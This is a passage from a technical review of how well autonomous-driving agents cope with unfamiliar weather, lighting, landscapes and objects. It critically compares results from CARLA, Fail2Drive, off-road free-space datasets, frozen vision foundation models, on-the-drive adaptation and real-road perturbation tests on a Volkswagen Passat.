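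A further test used the CARLA simulator and InterFuser, an agent with three cameras and lidar. The researchers extended the check to vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic lights. InterFuser committed no infractions with the original images, but with the repainted ones it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. The collisions are stronger evidence of a driving failure than the red lights, because the check compares the outlines of objects and could pass an image in which a traffic light has kept its shape but its red lamp has faded to grey.

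### Generative driving simulators

Several companies now have models that generate whole scenes and can change the weather in them on request. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with separate settings for weather, time of day, country, road layout, and the position, size and direction of other road users. In principle, an engineer could use it to vary a scene's look and its shape independently. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, its successor, GAIA-3, has a mode for "controlled visual diversity" in robustness tests.

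Waymo (2026) has a similar model, built on Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model Genie 3. It generates camera and lidar data and responds to the car's actions, so it can support closed-loop tests. A text prompt can change the same drive from noon to night or from sun to fog or snow. The examples include a tropical street with palm trees under snow, which a fleet of cars would almost never record. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, as Waymo shows with drives in Norway, Utah and Death Valley. This could let developers test a driving agent in a real desert's geometry without sending a car there. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lets users change the weather in a running simulation, though it isn't specific to driving.

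Waymo's announcement gives no scores for its driving agent in these scenes and no figure for how often objects stay in place when the weather changes. Wayve reports that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate of synthetic tests to a fifth of its earlier level but doesn't give the starting rate, so the fall could be from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

A model that redraws a scene may move or erase an obstacle. In the *AutoMT* experiments, for example, an image editor removed roadside trees to make room for pedestrians. Liang and colleagues considered the trees unimportant to the test, which is reasonable on a city street but wouldn't be on a forest track.

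An erased obstacle can distort a result in either direction. Suppose a generated snowstorm removes a parked car from the scene. If the test still uses the original positions of objects, an agent that drives through the apparently empty space is marked as having a collision it couldn't have foreseen. If the test uses the generated scene, the road is easier and the agent may pass only because the car is gone. Baresi and colleagues raise the related concern that simulators that learn their physics from data can misrepresent events such as collisions, so they kept a conventional simulator and repainted its images.

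A realism score won't necessarily drop when an obstacle is erased. One measure in *WorldLens* (2026), a benchmark for generated driving videos, rates how closely the vehicles and pedestrians in a video resemble real ones, so a missing pedestrian can't lower it. A more direct check compares the objects before and after the change. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses separate tolerances for the path and detected objects when it turns a scene snowy.

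An object check relies on a detector that may also fail in snow or fog. If the detector misses a pedestrian who is still faintly visible, the program discards a valid image, probably one of the hardest. The remaining images are then easier than real driving in that weather, so the agent's score is too high.

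## Does the agent still recognise roads and obstacles?

An agent can detect an obstacle and still drive into it. Gerstenecker and colleagues illustrate a CARLA drive in which vehicles block the whole road. TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, detects a vehicle in its path, plans to continue at full speed and crashes.

An agent can also drive well without recognising the scene correctly. When a parked car stands at an odd angle, TransFuser++ often predicts the angle at which parked cars stood in its training data, yet sometimes steers round the car safely. Pomerleau's network stayed on the highway by following the grass, with little need to recognise the road. Conversely, better image recognition wouldn't have prevented the crash at the blocked road. Recognition and driving therefore need separate tests.

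### Measuring free space

The usual recognition test off road is free-space detection, in which a network labels each pixel of an image as drivable (free space) or not. A meadow may have plenty of free space without having a road. *ORFD* (Min, Jiang et al., 2022) defines free space as any area that poses no threat to the vehicle's safety.

The standard score is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

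TP is the number of pixels the network correctly marks as free, FP is the number it wrongly marks as free, and FN is the number of free pixels it misses.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and 3,000 of them show free space. The network finds 2,700 of these, misses 300, and wrongly marks 600 pixels of the bank beside the track as free space. Its IoU is 2,700 / (2,700 + 600 + 300) = 75%. Its accuracy, the share of all pixels with the right label, is 91%. A network that marked nothing as free would still be 70% accurate, but its IoU would be zero.

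Many papers report the mean IoU (mIoU), which is the average IoU across all classes. In this example, the IoU for everything that isn't free space is 6,400 / 7,300 = 88%, so the mIoU is 81%. The same labels can therefore score 75% or 81%, depending on which measure the paper uses.

Neither version accounts for how dangerous an error is. If the network labels the image perfectly except for a 30-pixel rock, which it marks as free, its IoU for free space is 3,000 / 3,030 = 99%, even though the car may hit the rock.

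The correct labels can also be hard to define. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *STONE Dataset*, show an image with two patches of vegetation, only one of which their robot can cross. They therefore labelled ground by its shape. They drove a tracked robot around the countryside near Seoul, measured the height, slope and roughness of the ground it crossed, and marked other ground as potentially drivable if its measurements were similar enough. This meant they didn't have to label 50,878 frames by hand, but shape alone can't distinguish flat, deep mud from flat, firm soil.

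### What the off-road datasets cover

ORFD was, as far as its creators knew, the first dataset made for free-space detection off road. It pairs each camera image with a lidar scan. Its larger successor is ORAD-3D, which Min, Mei and colleagues (2025) present in *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*. Both come from short drives in China:

| | ORFD | ORAD-3D |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 12,198 | 57,808 |
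| Drives of about 100 m | 30 | 145 |
| Scenes | Woodland, farmland, grassland, countryside | Forest, fields, grassland, wilderness, riverside, rural areas, gravel, mud, cement, asphalt |
| Sun / rain / fog / snow | 43 / 26 / 15 / 16% | 41 / 26 / 25 / 8% |
| Bright light / daylight / twilight / darkness | 11 / 44 / 13 / 32% | 19 / 42 / 16 / 23% |

(For darkness, the ORFD paper prints a total of 4,510 images, but its three subsets add up to 3,910, which is the figure that fits the size of the dataset.)

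Neither dataset can replace the four landscapes of the 2021 benchmark. The ORAD-3D paper mentions deserts but lists none in its scene counts, and 22% of the images come from cement or asphalt roads. Both teams recorded with an ordinary Mazda passenger car, which limits how rough the terrain can be.

Neither paper gives scores by terrain, weather or light, and the test sets could hardly support them. ORAD-3D's test set has 343 snowy images, fewer than the 400 or so that an average drive produced, so a score for snow would be based on roughly 100 m of track. ORFD's test set has 359 snowy images and 359 twilight images. These are probably the same images, from a single drive. If so, a low score could be due to the snow, the twilight or that particular track.

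For OFF-Net, the network that accompanied ORFD in 2022, the shape of the ground was a better guide to free space than its appearance. Its overall IoU was 67.5% with camera images alone, 78.9% with surface normals alone, and 82.3% with both. Surface normals describe the direction the ground faces and come from lidar.

That was partly due to the network's limits. In *ROD*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) reached 96.7% on the same dataset with a camera-only model built on a pretrained image encoder. They report that earlier models do well in sunshine and clear weather but have more trouble in low light.

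The paper's comparison with older camera-only networks, which it lists at 41–70%, is less reliable. The accuracy, precision and recall in its table imply that free space fills about 5% of the image for the older networks and 27–29% for the others, so the two groups of scores can't come from the same calculation on the same test images.

On ORAD-3D, OFF-Net scored an mIoU of 62.4% and the camera-only model 70.3%. The newer dataset's labels distinguish puddles, rocks, vehicles, pedestrians and the blurred edge of the track, which gives a network more opportunities for error. The lower scores therefore don't show that its weather is worse or its terrain harder.

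*OT-Drive* (2026) comes closer to a test of generalization because it reports separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar conditions. In unfamiliar conditions, OFF-Net's mIoU fell from 92.3% to 68.4% on ORFD, but only from 88.3% to 85.8% on ORAD-3D. Perhaps ORAD-3D's larger training set covered more of the conditions in the test. But the unfamiliar portion of ORAD-3D appears to contain only four scenes, and these may have been easy.

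### Dust, rain and darkness off road

An older study does give scores by condition. Alves Ferreira Neto (2022), in *Visual-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning*, tested nine versions of a network on the mine-like test track and on unpaved roads in Brazil. Averaging the nine published scores gives:

| Place | Condition | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Test track | Day | 85.5% |
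| Test track | Day with dust | 84.4% |
| Test track | Night | 83.0% |
| Test track | Night with dust | 70.9% |
| Unpaved roads | Day | 74.1% |
| Unpaved roads | Rain | 58.0% |

Dust lowered the score by 1.1 points and darkness by 2.5, but the two together lowered it by 14.6. Headlights are a likely reason, because at night they light up the dust directly in front of the camera. In Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests, by contrast, night and an urban setting together lowered performance less than either did alone. The combined effect of two changes can be larger or smaller than the effect of either alone, depending on how they interact physically.

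The training images included night, rain and dust, so these drops mostly reflect poor visibility rather than unfamiliar conditions. The 16-point drop in rain is harder to interpret because the rainy and dry images may show different stretches of road.

### Fog, night, rain and snow on paved roads

ACDC, a standard benchmark for ordinary roads, contains real street images taken in fog, rain and snow, and at night. According to *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), it has 1,600 training and 406 validation images. It uses the same labels as Cityscapes, a dataset of city streets in good daytime conditions, so researchers can train a network on Cityscapes and test it on ACDC without changing the task.

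*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) reports an mIoU of 75.07% over all four conditions. The network was trained on labelled ACDC images, so all four were in its training data.

The method fits night least well. Fog, rain and snow changed the image's channels together, with a correlation above 0.8, but for darkness the correlation was about 0.5. The method corrects whole channels at a time, which suits even fog better than a street with lamps, headlights and deep shadows.

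The same paper includes a paired test on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds artificial fog to clear photographs. The densest fog (β = 0.02 per metre) reduces visibility to about 150 m, using a contrast threshold of 5% instead of 2%. Two fast networks with no special preparation for fog fell from 69.1% to 54.2% and from 77.8% to 56.1%. The streets were identical, so the whole loss comes from the change in appearance. Versions trained on clear and foggy copies of the same scenes lost only 2.5–2.8 points, but they had already seen this kind of fog in training.

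A high score on ACDC may not involve unfamiliar weather either. In one popular form of the test, a network trains on labelled Cityscapes images taken in clear weather and on unlabelled images of bad weather. *ICM* (2026) beat earlier methods at this task by more than 1.9 points. This result shows progress in adapting to known weather, but not how well the network would perform in unfamiliar conditions such as a sandstorm.

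### Paired drives with unfamiliar objects

Unlike the tests above, which all use still images, Fail2Drive scores closed-loop driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues released it in April 2026. It has 100 pairs of routes in one large CARLA town, and the routes average 219 m. The two routes in a pair share a location and traffic, but the second adds one of 17 new types of scenario. Developers are not allowed to train on these scenarios or on the new objects in them.

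The average relative drop was 22.8% for the seven learned models and 1.8% for the rule-based expert. But the researchers had extended the expert to handle the new scenarios, and it uses no camera, so its success doesn't prove that every obstacle can be recognised from an image.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of change. For the four strongest models, this table gives the relative change in the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate:

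| Type of change | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless distractions | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% |
| Unfamiliar reasons to brake | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% |
| Unfamiliar obstacles to steer round | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% |
| Situations that need new behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% |

The result in the last row is partly due to the choice of comparison. In three of its four scenario types, the familiar route is an ordinary drive with nothing in the way, so the models go from an easy task to a hard one. In most of the braking scenarios, they have to brake on both routes.

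In one braking test, a pedestrian crosses the road on the familiar route and an animal crosses on the altered one. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD, a model with six cameras, were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to detect an animal as a pedestrian when its legs looked human, and it drew its detection box around the legs. These models seem to have learned the shape of a pedestrian and to stop for a deer because its shape is similar enough.

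Custom obstacles were much harder for the four models, which scored between 11 and 23 out of 100 when large, plainly visible but unfamiliar objects blocked their lane. In one example, TransFuser++ doesn't detect an obstacle that appears clearly in its lidar data. This was a failure of recognition, unlike the crash at the blocked road.

One test places a wall across the road. In four cases out of five, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. The agent should stop and wait 60 seconds for the wall to disappear. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo, which has a single front camera, planned a path along the printed road and identified a vehicle in the picture.

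The picture alone can't explain the failures. TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures a flat surface whatever is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 receives object positions from the simulator instead of images. A score of zero also means no model passed the remaining case, a wall without a road on it. The models had probably never learned to stop and wait at a completely blocked road.

Drives behind pedestrians support the same conclusion. When a small group walked along the lane, SimLingo slowed down, but its language output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It hit the pedestrians in 87% of these drives. It detected something ahead that required a lower speed, but followed the people as if they were traffic and didn't stop when they did.

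### From detection to action

Newer models succeed far more often than the earlier ones, but their success rates still fall by a similar proportion on altered routes. *BLUE* (2026) lists success rates of 95.0% on the familiar routes and 75.0% on the altered ones for BridgeDrive, and 93.3% and 70.7% for TFv6. These are relative drops of 21.1% and 24.3%, close to the original average.

Training an agent on its own mistakes may help it act on what it detects. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) trains a model on situations it reaches under its own control, shortly before a driver would have to take over. On the altered routes, the model's success rate was about 8 points higher than SimLingo's. At the fully blocked road, it slowed and stopped, while SimLingo often kept its speed and hit the blocking vehicle.

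*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that detection isn't enough. It leaves the trained driving models unchanged and adds a program that can take over part of the driving, for example by controlling speed while the model steers. By itself, the AutoMoT model succeeded on 39 of 62 Bench2Drive routes. Adding a perception module and a safety filter raised this to 41, and the full system succeeded on 60, so most of the improvement came from deciding what to do about the surroundings.

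Better judgement of the scene also contributed. The full system uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to propose driving tasks. Replacing this model with simple decision trees reduced the number of successes from 60 to 50.

On Fail2Drive, an early version of the system raised AutoMoT's success rate from 64% to 82%, averaged over familiar and altered routes. A later version raised BridgeDrive's success rate from 85.0% to 96.5%. The earlier result is better evidence of generalization because Huang and colleagues had used Fail2Drive routes to improve the system by the time of the later one.

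General-purpose models show a similar gap between description and driving on ORAD-3D. Min and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to write the dataset's scene descriptions. When they asked it to plan a path through such scenes without training it for the task, it failed in 82.55% of cases by the benchmark's measure. Two systems that adapt similar models to driving still failed in more than half of cases.

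### New objects and new scenery

None of Fail2Drive's 17 scenario types changes the landscape, the sun or the weather, so its 22.8% figure doesn't estimate how much a desert or a snowstorm would reduce performance. Because it tests strange objects but not strange scenery, it also can't show which is the bigger problem.

Unfamiliar objects affect how to interpret a failure in a new landscape. A real desert may contain boulders, camels and half-buried fences as well as pale sand. An agent that follows the track perfectly could still hit a boulder because its training data contained none, and it might have hit the same boulder on a suburban street. A test in a simulated desert containing only CARLA's usual cars and traffic cones would not reveal this weakness.

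Fail2Drive's closest test to weather variation is a stop sign partly covered in snow, one of several altered signs. HiP-AD, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 coped with them, but SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of drives. The violations occurred with the coverings that hid most of the sign, including the snow. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as a failure to stop.

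## What makes an agent less sensitive to appearance?

The simplest way to make an agent less sensitive to appearance is to vary the appearance of its training data. Researchers have also tried simplifying the image before it reaches the driving network, training the network to act the same way on altered images, reusing image encoders trained on far larger datasets, and letting the agent keep learning as it drives.

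### Varied training data

Training penalises an agent for relying on a misleading cue only if the cue fails in some of the recordings, so the recordings need to vary. The basic imitation agent in *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) learned only from clear-day drives in CARLA's Town 1. Its success rate in Town 2 was a quarter of its rate in Town 1. On a cloudy day after rain, it didn't complete a single drive, even in Town 1. The imitation agent in the 2017 CARLA study, by contrast, had trained in four kinds of weather, and new weather hardly affected it.

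Müller and colleagues tried two ways of adding variety. Data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images, raised one image-based agent's scores in both towns, but the agent completed no drives in the wet weather. Domain randomization worked better. An agent trained in 12 kinds of weather, not including the test weather, completed some of the drives but was still far from reliable.

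Mallak and Maalouf compared training seasons. They trained the same small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, on five recordings from summer, spring or snowy winter. These are its success rates in unfamiliar conditions:

| Training season | All tests | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 52.4% | 65.5% | 50.0% | 36.3% |
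| Winter with snow | 50.9% | 98.0% | 49.1% | 40.5% |
| Spring | 45.4% | 77.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% |

Mallak and Maalouf recommend winter training for agents that will face one change at a time, because the winter-trained agent scored 98.0% on such tests. That score probably reflects an easier test more than any benefit of snow. In their published list of conditions, only one differs from the winter training in a single factor, and it replaces cars with animals. Going from snowy winter to dry summer counts as two changes, season and weather. The summer agent's single changes included night and a move to town, which are much harder. Over all tests, winter and summer training differ by only 1.5 points.

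More data also helps less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a gain of 11.8 points from using 14 recordings instead of 5, but the 5 are from spring and the 14 from summer. When all the recordings are from summer, going from 5 to 14 raises the success rate from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points. The other 7.0 points come from the change of season. An agent trained on a single autumn recording still reached 51.5%, so in this range the content of the recordings seems to matter at least as much as their number.

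Combining conditions in training helps more, though it slightly lowers success in some conditions. The BLIP-2 agent trained only on rural summer days succeeded in 63.6% of drives among animals in town on a dry day. After Mallak and Maalouf added rural nights and urban days to its training, it succeeded in 87.5%, although the added recordings contained cars and no animals. Its success rate fell from 100% to 98.9% in the original training condition and from 99.1% to 94.1% in snow.

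### Reducing the image to a map of the road

Müller and colleagues' main proposal was to keep the driving network from receiving the camera image at all. Their system has three parts:

- A labelling network marks each pixel of the image as "road" or "not road".
- A driving network receives only this two-colour map and a command such as "turn left". It chooses the directions to two points, 5 m and 20 m ahead.
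- A simple controller steers towards the nearer point and keeps the truck or car at its target speed.

The map contains no colour, texture or shadow, so the driving network can't learn to depend on them. Any remaining sensitivity to appearance is in the labelling network, which developers can train and test separately. Later, So and colleagues used the same idea off road, with more types of label.

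In the wet weather, this system did better than domain randomization in both towns. Adding data augmentation doubled its success rate in the hardest test, which combined the new town with the new weather.

The comparison somewhat favours the road map, because the labelling network was trained on Cityscapes, a large set of real photographs from dozens of cities, while the agents that drove directly from images were trained only in the simulator. Some of the road map's advantage may therefore come from the extra photographs. Giving the other agents an image encoder trained on Cityscapes would have separated the effect of the photographs from that of the road map.

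The choice of photographs certainly mattered. Müller and colleagues trained the labelling network on several datasets and measured its mean IoU, the average overlap with the correct labels:

| Training images | Score in the simulator | Score on real streets |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 97.5% | 56.7% |
| Cityscapes | 92.2% | 87.4% |
| Cityscapes and two other street datasets | 91.2% | 76.6% |

Adding two more datasets of real streets lowered the score on real streets by almost 11 points. The test set had only 36 images from one urban area, so the size of this drop is uncertain, but it suggests that more varied data does not always help.

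Even the best version of the labelling network made mistakes, especially in complex lighting. Müller and colleagues therefore trained the driving network on the labelling network's output instead of the simulator's perfect labels, so that it could learn to drive with imperfect labels.

They then put the system on a one-fifth-scale robotic truck without further training. In 11 trials on stretches of 10 to 50 m, the best agent that drove directly from images succeeded three times. The full system succeeded nine times without data augmentation and all 11 times with it. On three longer routes totalling 2.8 km, it missed 4 of 23 turns at the first attempt and needed rescuing once, after getting stuck on a kerb. The truck also drove on wet and snowy roads and at dusk, but the paper doesn't score these conditions separately.

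A map of the road leaves out a lot that a driver needs, including lane markings, signs, traffic lights and the movement of other vehicles. It also can't recover an edge that isn't visible in the camera image. On a sand track across sand, the labelling network would have no clear edge to label, and the driving network would have no way to detect any error in the labels.

### Training for the same decision on altered images

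Another approach leaves the image intact but trains the agent to act the same way when its appearance changes. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, call their version SCPL. During training, a program makes an altered copy of each camera image, and the agent's loss includes a penalty for reacting differently to the two:

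policy loss = usual loss + β · KL(π(original) ‖ π(altered))

Here π is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to its possible actions, β is the weight of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose an agent can either brake or not. If it brakes with a probability of 90% on the original image and 50% on the altered one, the divergence is 0.37. An agent that ignored the image would have a divergence of zero, but it would drive badly and so do poorly on the usual loss, which rewards good driving.

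SCPL also requires the agent's estimate of future reward to stay the same on the altered image and when a mask hides all but the most influential pixels. In addition, it trains the encoder to predict the next state and reward, which should favour features that matter for driving.

Sun and colleagues trained agents on a CARLA highway at clear noon and tested them in five other conditions. The table gives the average distance each agent drove without a collision, presumably in metres. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. SVEA adds altered images when training the estimate of future reward, but lacks SCPL's other parts.

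| Condition | SAC | SVEA | SCPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear noon (training) | 472 | 297 | 643 |
| Wet noon | 468 | 353 | 564 |
| Hard rain at noon | 306 | 268 | 442 |
| Wet sunset | 23 | 125 | 271 |
| Soft rain at sunset | 45 | 22 | 243 |
| Moderate rain at sunset | 44 | 42 | 242 |

Sunset shortened driving distance far more than rain did. SAC drove 306 in hard rain at noon but only 23 at a wet sunset. Some of the test conditions have slippery roads, so the shift isn't purely visual. But the road should be about equally slippery at a wet noon and a wet sunset, and distance still fell between them by more than half for SCPL (from 564 to 271) and by 95% for SAC. A low sun brings long shadows, glare and orange light, none of which appeared in training.

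SCPL drove 69% farther in the test conditions than the best earlier method, an average of 352 against 208. About four-fifths of that advantage came from the three sunsets, where the earlier method drove no more than 63. In hard rain at noon, SCPL led by 442 to 406, well within the variation between runs. SVEA drove a much shorter distance than SAC in the training weather, which shows that altered images can also make learning harder.

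The paper tests the parts of its method separately only on simulated robots with distracting video backgrounds. In those tests, training the reward estimate on altered and masked images raised the average score from 145 to 733. Adding the penalty on actions raised it to 819, and the complete method scored 853. If driving is similar, most of the improvement comes from the consistent reward estimate.

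Any such method is limited by the artificial alterations used in training. Sun and colleagues argue mathematically that an agent loses little reward if its actions stay similar between training and test images. But during training, the penalty can only compare original images with artificially altered ones. An agent that reacts consistently to random colours could still fail under a low sun if none of the alterations resembled long shadows.

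### Frozen vision foundation models

Developers can use an image encoder already trained on a very large and varied collection of pictures instead of producing the variety themselves. They freeze the weights of this encoder, known as a vision foundation model, and train only the driving part on top of it.

Wang and colleagues did this with DINOv3, which learned from pictures without human labels. They put it into the three planners from their repainting experiments and added a small trainable network to compress its output. They also tried domain randomization, training the original planners on five of the repainted styles. The table shows how much of its score each version lost on the other five styles:

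| Planner | Standard training | Domain randomization | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

On the repainted images, the frozen encoder also roughly halved the share of paths that left the road. For DiffusionDrive, the share was 10.0% with standard training and 9.1% with domain randomization. With frozen DINOv3 it was 5.0%, the same as on the original images.

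These planners had not trained on repainted images, but DINOv3 had probably trained on similar styles, since its large training set must include plenty of snow, rain and sunsets. The method therefore moves the varied training from the planner to DINOv3's pretraining, which others have already done.

Keeping the weights fixed is essential. In a separate test with a smaller DINOv3, Wang and colleagues compared a frozen encoder with one that they trained further along with the planner, which is known as fine-tuning:

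| Encoder | Original images | Repainted images | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.4 | 84.5 | 2.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4 | 79.9 | 7.5% |

Both versions started from the same pretrained weights, so pretraining alone can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning teaches the encoder to use whatever reduces error on the driving data, including colours and textures that happen to correlate with the right path in that data. Fine-tuning also raised the score on NAVSIM's standard test by 0.4 points, so a developer who looked only at that test would have chosen the fine-tuned version, even though it is less robust.

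Mallak and Maalouf found even larger benefits in closed loop. All the agents below learned from the same 14 summer recordings, and the success rates are averages over unfamiliar conditions. Some of the times follow from ratios in the paper:

| Image processing | Success rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no pretraining | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer, no pretraining | 57.2% | 17 ms |
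| Frozen DINO | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Frozen CLIP | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| Frozen BLIP-2 | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

The pretrained encoders added 27 to 31 points to the vision transformer's score, while nearly tripling the number of summer recordings added 4.8 points. Network design also mattered, since the transformer scored 17 points higher than the convolutional network without pretraining. Giving the transformer the last 16 frames instead of one lowered its success rate to 49.2%.

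BLIP-2's delay of about 2.4 seconds makes it too slow for real driving in this form. At 50 km/h, a car travels 33 m in that time. In a drive of less than seven seconds, the agent would have time for only two or three decisions, so the simulator presumably paused for each one, which would mean the 88.5% doesn't reflect the effect of the delay. DINO scores 4.5 points lower but responds almost 60 times as fast.

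### Why a pretrained model can still fail

Results from Fail2Drive, the paired CARLA benchmark with unfamiliar objects and situations, look less encouraging. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, lost 23.1% of its combined score, compared with 15.1% for HiP-AD and 16.5% for TransFuser++. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that vision-language pretraining alone doesn't necessarily help an agent generalize.

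The two sets of results are compatible because the tests change different things. Wang and colleagues changed how scenes looked but kept the right path the same. Most of Fail2Drive's changes require the agent to deal with a new kind of obstacle or to do something it has rarely practised, such as waiting at a blocked road. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of obstacles and reacts correctly to half of those. It passes 40% of the tests, and perfect recognition would raise that only to 50%.

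PlanT 2.0 uses no camera images, so changes in light or colour cannot affect it. It still lost 25.0% of its combined score, more than any of the other strong models.

SimLingo's result is also a weak test of pretraining because the models differ in their sensors, design and training data. SimLingo has one camera, for example, while HiP-AD has six. SimLingo did better than TransFuser++ in one comparison, where removing the main warning sign from a construction site lowered SimLingo's score from 76 to 56 and TransFuser++'s from 33 to zero. A fair test would compare two copies of the same model, one with pretraining and one without, on the same routes.

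Freezing the encoder also doesn't stop an agent from using the wrong cue. Wang and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it prevents the planner from exploiting visual shortcuts. Even if a good encoder can tell grass from asphalt at noon and at dusk, the trainable part can still learn to steer by the grass. With a frozen encoder, Pomerleau's network might have followed the verge more reliably in bad light and still driven off the road at the guardrail.

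The same planners also remained weak in difficult traffic. On NAVSIM's set of harder scenes, the frozen encoder raised their scores from 25.2 to 30.4, from 27.1 to 33.1 and from 45.4 to 46.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that research can now turn from appearance to the structure of scenes. That seems premature, since their ten styles include neither night nor a new landscape.

### Learning while driving

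An agent can also update its idea of what drivable ground looks like as it drives. An early example is the desert road finder of Dahlkamp and colleagues, which kept relearning the track's appearance from ground that the car's lasers had just checked. Their car won the DARPA Grand Challenge, and they concluded from its logs that it couldn't have driven fast enough to win without the camera. A car that sees farther can drive faster because it has more distance in which to stop. Ignoring reaction time, braking distance grows with the square of speed, so seeing four times as far allows about twice the speed.

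*Learning-on-the-Drive* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2023) extends this method with a neural network. The vehicle's lidar is reliable only up to about 30 m, so the program labels each image a few seconds later, when the vehicle has driven close enough to measure the shape of the ground in it. The network learns from these labels to judge ground up to 100 m away. It scores how easy the ground is to cross instead of only marking it as drivable or not.

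Chen and colleagues tested the method on recordings from green forest in Pittsburgh and dry yellow hills in California. After 45 seconds of learning, its predictions were on average 43.4% better than those from lidar alone and 164% better than those from camera-based methods that didn't adapt. These are open-loop results from four recordings of 75 seconds each. At 10 m/s, a vehicle would cover 450 m in those 45 seconds, so a short test drive in a new landscape could end before the method had any effect.

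Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues (2024), in *SALON*, combine adaptation with a frozen foundation model and let the system drive. Their all-terrain vehicle measures how rough the ground feels through its suspension and motion sensors. It stores each measurement with DINOv2's description of how that ground looked, then predicts the roughness of similar ground ahead. The prediction includes a penalty for uncertainty:

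risk-adjusted roughness = expected roughness + k × uncertainty

The operator sets k through a risk setting, and a higher value makes the vehicle avoid ground it has little experience with. Before its first drive on grass, the system overestimated how rough grass would be. Less than ten seconds later, it could distinguish smooth grass from rough vegetation.

Sivaprakasam and colleagues compared SALON with four other systems over five laps of one course. The safety driver intervened 23 times with a system that used only the shape of the ground, and 22 times with one that used a fixed set of terrain labels. SALON's cautious setting needed three interventions, all in the first two laps. Velociraptor, which also uses a vision foundation model but doesn't adapt, needed four and drove faster. The pretrained features may therefore explain most of the improvement over the simpler systems. The benefit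 of adapting was that SALON needed only a hundredth to a thousandth as much training data, by its developers' estimate.

A vehicle cannot learn about trees or cliffs through its suspension or wheels, because it would first have to hit a tree or drive off a cliff. SALON's operator therefore clicks on a tree in one image before the first drive, and the system treats everything that looks similar as impassable. It also avoids anything that looks unlike all the ground in its earlier images. This is sensible when a strange object lies in the bushes, but a vehicle prepared in a forest might treat all the sand at the edge of a desert as an obstacle and never drive onto it to learn otherwise.

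## Do the results hold on real roads?

The results partly hold on real roads. Glare, mud and water on the windscreen can make a real camera-driven car crash, as simulations suggest, but the size of a simulated effect is a poor guide to what happens on the road. The most direct evidence comes from Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco's *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). They applied the same artificial effects to recordings and to the live sensors of a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street.

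The car ran two driving systems in turn. One was a version of DAVE-2, the small camera network from the group's earlier simulator tests, which only steered while the car held 20 km/h. The other, Autoware Mini, used lidar to find obstacles and followed a stored map, with satellite positioning accurate to about 2 cm. The researchers had 41 effects for camera images, each at five strengths, and 31 for lidar, each at three. That makes 298 combinations, which they tested in three stages:

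- At model level, they altered a 128-second recording of the street and measured how far each system's output changed.
- With hardware in the loop, they replayed recordings on the car's own computers to check whether each effect ran fast enough for live use. The limit was 33 milliseconds per camera image and 200 per lidar scan.
- On the vehicle, they altered the live sensor data while the system drove. They started at full strength and reduced it after each failure, for a total of 119 drives.

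Another 30 drives, in real mud, water and glare as well as normal conditions, bring the total to 745 runs.

The limit on processing time ruled out some of the effects that matter most for weather. The camera's fog and rain filters were too slow to use on the road. Two detailed models of snow in lidar data took an average of 22 and 36 seconds per scan, so the researchers added simpler versions of snow, rain and fog that remove lidar points at random. The share of points that remain falls exponentially with distance, as contrast does in fog. The program also adds false points close to the car to imitate reflections from snowflakes and droplets.

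### Recordings against the road

Of the 36 camera effects that ran fast enough, 15 made the car fail at one or more strengths. This table compares some of them with their effect on the recording, measured as the mean squared change in steering-wheel angle (in radians):

| Effect | Change on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Failed at the four highest strengths |
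| False colour | 1.76 | Failed at the three highest |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Failed at the three highest |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at full strength |
| Reduced brightness | 0.56 | Failed at full strength only |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Failed at the three highest |
| Snow | 0.21 | Completed at full strength |
| Greyscale | 0.12 | Completed at full strength |

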